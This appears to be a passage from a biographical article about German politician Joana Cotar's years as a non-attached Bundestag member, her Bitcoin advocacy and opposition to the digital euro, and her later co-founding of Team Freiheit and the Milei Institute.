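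Her resignation is therefore useful evidence about the AfD's relations with foreign governments and its internal habits, but much weaker evidence about extremism. The public record doesn't establish why she left. By November 2022, her objections to the party's course may have reduced her influence as the party moved further along it, and losing influence may have given her less reason to keep those objections to herself. It is also unclear whether she would have stayed if the members had chosen her and Wundrak the year before.

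## Independent member and the end of her mandate, 2022 to 2025

Cotar kept her seat when she left the AfD group in November 2022, but she could do much less with it. To submit another minor interpellation, for instance, she would have needed 36 other members to sign.

### What a member without a group can do

The rights of non-attached members rest largely on the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 13 June 1989 in a case that Thomas Wüppesahl brought. He had left the Greens after internal disputes, and their parliamentary group expelled him in January 1988. *Parlamentarische Redezeitordnung und fraktionslose Abgeordnete*, a study of speaking time in the Bavarian state parliament, still treats the judgment as the leading decision.

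The court ruled against Wüppesahl on one point, holding that a group may recall an expelled member from the committee it had sent him to, as Lenz and Schulz (2018) explain in *Der Ausschussrückruf als "kleiner Fraktionsausschluss"*. But it also held that every member must be able to work on a committee, so the president of the Bundestag assigns non-attached members a place. They can speak and propose motions there but cannot vote.

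Non-attached members have no committee vote partly because it would give them disproportionate weight. Committees reflect the strength of the groups in the plenary, and one vote in a committee of 30 counts for 3.3 per cent, whereas a single member makes up 0.14 per cent of a Bundestag of 736. According to *Fraktionslos, machtlos, rechtlos?* (Bäcker 2022), the court considered argument the most important part of a single member's committee work and therefore saw no constitutional need for a vote. Of the two judges who disagreed, one thought it unconstitutional to deny non-attached members a vote, while the other thought the constitution gave them no general right to take part in committees.

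Nobody may restrict a member's vote in the plenary, but a single vote rarely decides anything, so speaking time matters more. The Federal Constitutional Court requires the Bundestag to give non-attached members an appropriate share of it, depending on the difficulty of the subject, the length of the debate and whether other non-attached members pursue the same aims. Berlin's constitutional court later rejected a fixed allowance of three minutes per agenda item because it left no room for judging individual cases.

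A single member can also put short questions to the government, ask to change the agenda and propose amendments at a bill's second reading. Wüppesahl proposed 70 amendments to a health reform and, by his own count, more than 500 to the bill on monetary union with East Germany. A single member can also make formal declarations in the plenary, according to the Bundestag's research services. But most other initiatives, including bills, need the support of as many members as it takes to form a parliamentary group.

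The practical losses are at least as serious. Members of a group can rely on its publicly funded staff and on colleagues who follow other subjects. A non-attached member has only a few personal employees and some help from the parliament's administration, which supplies and prepares material but does not write political arguments. Bäcker concludes that such members remain politically weak and that speeches are their only chance to show the public their work in parliament.

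Cotar sat on the digital committee, where she had once been the AfD's lead member. She could still question ministers and experts there but could no longer vote. The pseudonymous blogger yeolddoc, a hostile critic, concedes in *Was haben Bitcoiner eigentlich von Joana Cotar?* that she first attracted notice with well-founded questions in that committee about Bitcoin and Lightning, a system for fast small payments built on Bitcoin.

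### A minute on the digital euro

On 8 November 2023 the Bundestag debated the digital euro, electronic money that the European Central Bank (ECB) would issue to the public alongside cash. Money in an ordinary bank account, by contrast, is a claim on a commercial bank. The ECB had begun the project's preparation phase a week earlier. According to a later motion in the Bundestag, the earliest possible launch would be in 2027 or 2028.

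The CDU/CSU had tabled a motion asking the government to commit to approving a digital euro only if the Bundestag had voted for it first (Bundestag, 2023). The AfD had its own motion to keep cash as the only legal tender and prevent the surveillance of citizens through central bank money.

Before Cotar spoke, Bundestag vice-president Katrin Göring-Eckardt, who was chairing the session, told her not to use the print on her T-shirt as part of her speech. The minutes, *Stenografischer Bericht, 133. Sitzung* (2023), do not describe the print. It was probably a Bitcoin shirt, since yeolddoc mentions that she wore one for a speech against central bank money, apparently earlier that year.

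Cotar argued that nobody needed the digital euro because people could already pay electronically, use cash for privacy, or hold Bitcoin if they had had enough of state-issued money. She said it was useful only to the ECB and to politicians who wanted "total surveillance" of citizens. She compared the ECB's promises of data protection with those made when the euro was introduced, such as the rule that no state would have to pay another's debts. She also said that China used digital money to control people, and warned that a German government might block payment for a flight once someone had used up a carbon budget, or stop donations to inconvenient organisations. She therefore considered a binding vote on the details irrelevant and wanted the government to oppose the whole project.

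Members of the AfD applauded. Alois Rainer of the CDU/CSU, who spoke next, called the speech nonsense and conspiracy theory and told her to read the European Commission's proposal, which he said strengthened cash. He had a good point about the text, since the Commission's draft law of June 2023 expressly ruled out programmable money, meaning money that its issuer can restrict to certain purchases. But Cotar was predicting that politicians would later break such promises, which no draft law can disprove. The weakness of her argument is that it would count against almost any public database or payment system. She also offered no evidence for her claim about China, though she had little time to do so.

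Rainer referred to Cotar's "minute" of speaking time. That is short for an argument about the future of money, but the Bundestag may still have allowed more than the court required. Robert Farle, another non-attached member, also spoke against the digital euro, immediately after Rainer, and the chair could have treated one of them as speaking for both. Farle had already spoken that day in a debate on Belarus, and a CDU/CSU member called out to ask how many more times he would speak. Cotar spoke in only one debate that Wednesday. The total number of speeches she gave as an independent is not known.

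### "Bitcoin im Bundestag"

The speech was part of a larger campaign. In 2023 Cotar launched "Bitcoin im Bundestag", an initiative to inform members of parliament and their staff about Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central issuer. A network of computers keeps a shared record of all payments, and its software limits the supply to 21 million coins.

The kickoff event took place in the Bundestag. Roman Reher, who runs the German Bitcoin channel Blocktrainer, and Kristian Kläger, head of the company terahash.energy, gave introductory talks. Daniel van Heel reported good attendance in a sympathetic guest post for Bitcoin Magazine, *Bitcoin Enters the Conversation within the German Parliament*. The organisers kept cameras out of the main event so that members would not get into trouble with their party leaders. Members preferred to sit at the back, and the organisers invited ordinary visitors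 to sit at the front.

Cotar described Bitcoin as apolitical and free money that nobody can censor and that even one's worst enemy can use. This was its main attraction for her, because she feared that a state could block payments. She wanted people to be able to keep their coins themselves, without a bank or trading platform that could freeze them.

Her most ambitious demand was to make Bitcoin legal tender, which creditors would in principle have to accept. "I would like bitcoin to be legal tender in Germany", she told Rivi (2024) in *Joana Cotar*, an interview for the Bitcoin news site Atlas21. An earlier report, Bitcoin Magazine's *German Parliament Member Wants To Make Bitcoin Legal Tender*, shows that she meant to start with an examination of the legal framework. She also acknowledged the risks of money laundering and tax evasion and wanted the state to combat them without stifling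 innovation.

Germany could hardly have taken this step alone, because the European Union is responsible for monetary policy in the eurozone. The demand also put Cotar at odds with the AfD members who had applauded her. They wanted cash to remain the only legal tender, which would exclude both Bitcoin and a digital euro.

She also made two economic arguments. The first was that Bitcoin mining could stabilise power grids. Miners run computers that confirm payments in return for new coins, and these use a great deal of electricity. In principle, miners can buy surplus power on windy days and switch off when power is scarce. But in the same interview, Cotar complained that companies were leaving Germany because they could not pay their energy bills. Miners would face high energy bills too, and their expensive machines earn nothing while switched off.

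The second was that the state should hold Bitcoin as a reserve and a protection against inflation. Bitcoin's record as a protection against inflation is mixed. In 2022, when German inflation was at its highest in decades, Bitcoin lost more than half its value.

This argument became topical in the summer of 2024, when the authorities sold some 50,000 bitcoins that Saxony had seized in a case against the operators of the illegal film site movie2k. According to Blocktrainer's *Exclusive interview with MP Joana Cotar*, she wrote to Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Finance Minister Christian Lindner and Saxony's premier, Michael Kretschmer, asking them not to rush the sale. Atlas21's *Vendita di bitcoin del governo tedesco*, which reported her criticism, put the remaining holdings at 40,359 bitcoins, worth about 2.3 billion dollars. The authorities sold these soon afterwards.

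In the authorities' defense, German criminal procedure allows them to sell seized property early if it might lose much of its value, and they have no mandate to speculate with it. Financially, Cotar was right for the time being. The figures from Atlas21 imply a sale price of about 57,000 dollars per bitcoin, and the price passed 100,000 dollars in December 2024. At the Bitcoin Amsterdam conference in autumn 2024, she blamed the sale on "misinformed" politicians, the International Business Times reported.

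### Did the campaign inform anyone?

The sharpest criticism came from yeolddoc, a blogger within the Bitcoin community, who argued that the initiative was meant to win Bitcoin supporters over to Cotar rather than to persuade politicians of Bitcoin's merits. In the blogger's view, it gave her a reason to appear at conferences and on popular channels, where she could then talk about migration, the pandemic and the government's failings. As evidence, the blogger quotes Samuel Kullmann, a Swiss politician who shared a stage with her at a Bitcoin conference in September 2023 and urged the audience to help her get re-elected in 2025. The blogger also writes that she had held no information events for politicians.

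That number was out of date after the kickoff event. Cotar also invited four politicians to an October 2024 event on Bitcoin strategies for nation states, but it is not known whether any of them came. She did not seek re-election, which makes it less likely that the campaign was mainly a way to keep her seat. Kullmann made his appeal on his own initiative, although nothing suggests that she objected.

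It is less clear how many colleagues she reached. Van Heel, who was well disposed towards her, does not say how many members attended, and the number cannot be checked because attendance was private, though that privacy may have encouraged members to come. Her campaign depended on colleagues in other parties, but he and yeolddoc agree that her AfD past was a handicap because those parties avoided any association with the AfD. No bill or government decision is known to have resulted from the campaign.

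Van Heel's claim that Cotar could put Bitcoin on the agenda only because she no longer belonged to a party is doubtful. The AfD would probably have let her pursue the subject and given her better parliamentary tools. Earlier in 2022, she and other AfD members had asked the government about Germany's appeal to the crypto industry, and its reply appeared as *Deutschlands Standortattraktivität für das Krypto-Ökosystem*. In October 2025, after she had left parliament, the AfD group tabled *Strategisches Potenzial von Bitcoin erkennen*, a motion for restraint in taxing and regulating Bitcoin. As an independent, she did have more freedom to choose her priorities, and perhaps a slightly better chance of attracting members of other parties to an event.

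### Talks about a new party and the decision not to stand

The suspicion that Cotar was campaigning also rested on reports that she was working on a party modelled on the early AfD. Citing Die Welt and the Catholic newspaper Die Tagespost, yeolddoc writes that by late 2023 she had been doing so for months. The others involved were reportedly Markus Krall, a libertarian writer, and Hans-Georg Maaßen, who chaired the Werteunion, an association of conservatives close to the CDU. Maaßen had led the domestic intelligence service before Thomas Haldenwang, whom Cotar had called a "puppet".

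In an update from January 2024, yeolddoc adds that Cotar had confirmed she was talking to Maaßen. The blogger is the only source for this confirmation, and it is unclear how far the talks went. The Werteunion became a party under Maaßen in February 2024, but Cotar remained without a party until the end of her term. If she hoped to return to parliament with a new party, she gave up the idea before the next election.

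In 2024 Cotar announced that she would not stand again. In her book, she writes that she left the Bundestag voluntarily because she had realised that nothing in the political system would change unless someone broke up its old structures. She describes a parliament more concerned with money, posts and party rivalry than with good solutions, and says she lost all trust in the state and in current politics.

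Her disappointment may well be sincere, but she was also giving up a seat she had almost no chance of keeping. Without a party she could not run on a state list, so she would have had to win a constituency. Bäcker notes that independent candidates have won constituencies only in 1949, when three did. Cotar had lost by a wide margin in Frankfurt in 2021, even as the candidate of an established party.

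After the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, the Bundestag election took place on 23 February 2025, seven months early. A member's mandate ends when the newly elected Bundestag first meets. Das Parlament reported that this had to happen by 25 March, and the Bundeswahlleiterin's *Veränderungen im 21. Deutschen Bundestag* gives that date as the start of a new member's term. By then, Cotar had sat in the Bundestag for almost seven and a half years, including a little over two as an independent.

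### Team Freiheit, the Milei Institute and the book

Later in 2025, Cotar returned to party politics by co-founding Team Freiheit ("Team Freedom") with Frauke Petry, who had left the AfD five years before her. Brussels Signal's *Ex-AfD MPs found Javier Milei Institute for 'radical deregulation' in Germany* describes Team Freiheit as a small libertarian party.

On 4 December 2025, Cotar, Frauke Petry and others founded the Javier Milei Institute for Deregulation in Europe, a think-tank named after Argentina's libertarian president. Petry said it would draw up a catalogue of measures to cut regulation in Germany, modelled on the one the economist Federico Sturzenegger had prepared for Milei. The institute's first project was a conference planned for early 2026. The founders included Barbara Kolm, a member of the Austrian parliament for the Freedom Party (FPÖ), which had signed a cooperation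 agreement with United Russia, President Vladimir Putin's party, in 2016. Kolm is a surprising partner for Cotar, who had left the AfD over its closeness to Moscow, although the think-tank deals with deregulation rather than foreign policy.

Cotar's book appeared the following year. It ends with 15 proposals, most of which would reduce the power of parties or the state. She wants referendums, a new electoral system that breaks the power of party lists, term limits, required qualifications for members and ministers, and personal liability for politicians. She also wants to take money out of the political system, stop state funding for non-governmental organisations, pass fewer laws and sharply limit the influence of the EU.

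Some of her complaints in the book are well founded. She attacks the governing parties for raising state funding for parties after their heavy losses in 2017, an increase the Constitutional Court struck down in 2023. Her criticism of committees that meet in private also fits her experience on the digital committee. Other stories are harder to check, because she names colleagues only where the press had already reported the story. When she broke with the AfD in 2022, she accused it of bullying and a fight for posts, but in the book she describes intrigue and bullying as normal in parliamentary groups generally.

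Cotar writes in the preface that "parties are part of the problem" and not the solution, although she had helped to found one, Team Freiheit, only months before. The preface does not mention the new party, and no explanation from her is known. She may have had little choice under German law. Only parties can submit state lists, and a new electoral system needs a majority in the Bundestag, so even opponents of party power need a party to win one. But in the same preface she recalls believing in 2017 that she and her AfD colleagues were different, and then finding that the system absorbs even people who want to change it. That account leaves open why Team Freiheit should fare better.

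The party has hardly had the chance so far. Brussels Signal still called it small in December 2025, and the party is not known to have won any seats since.
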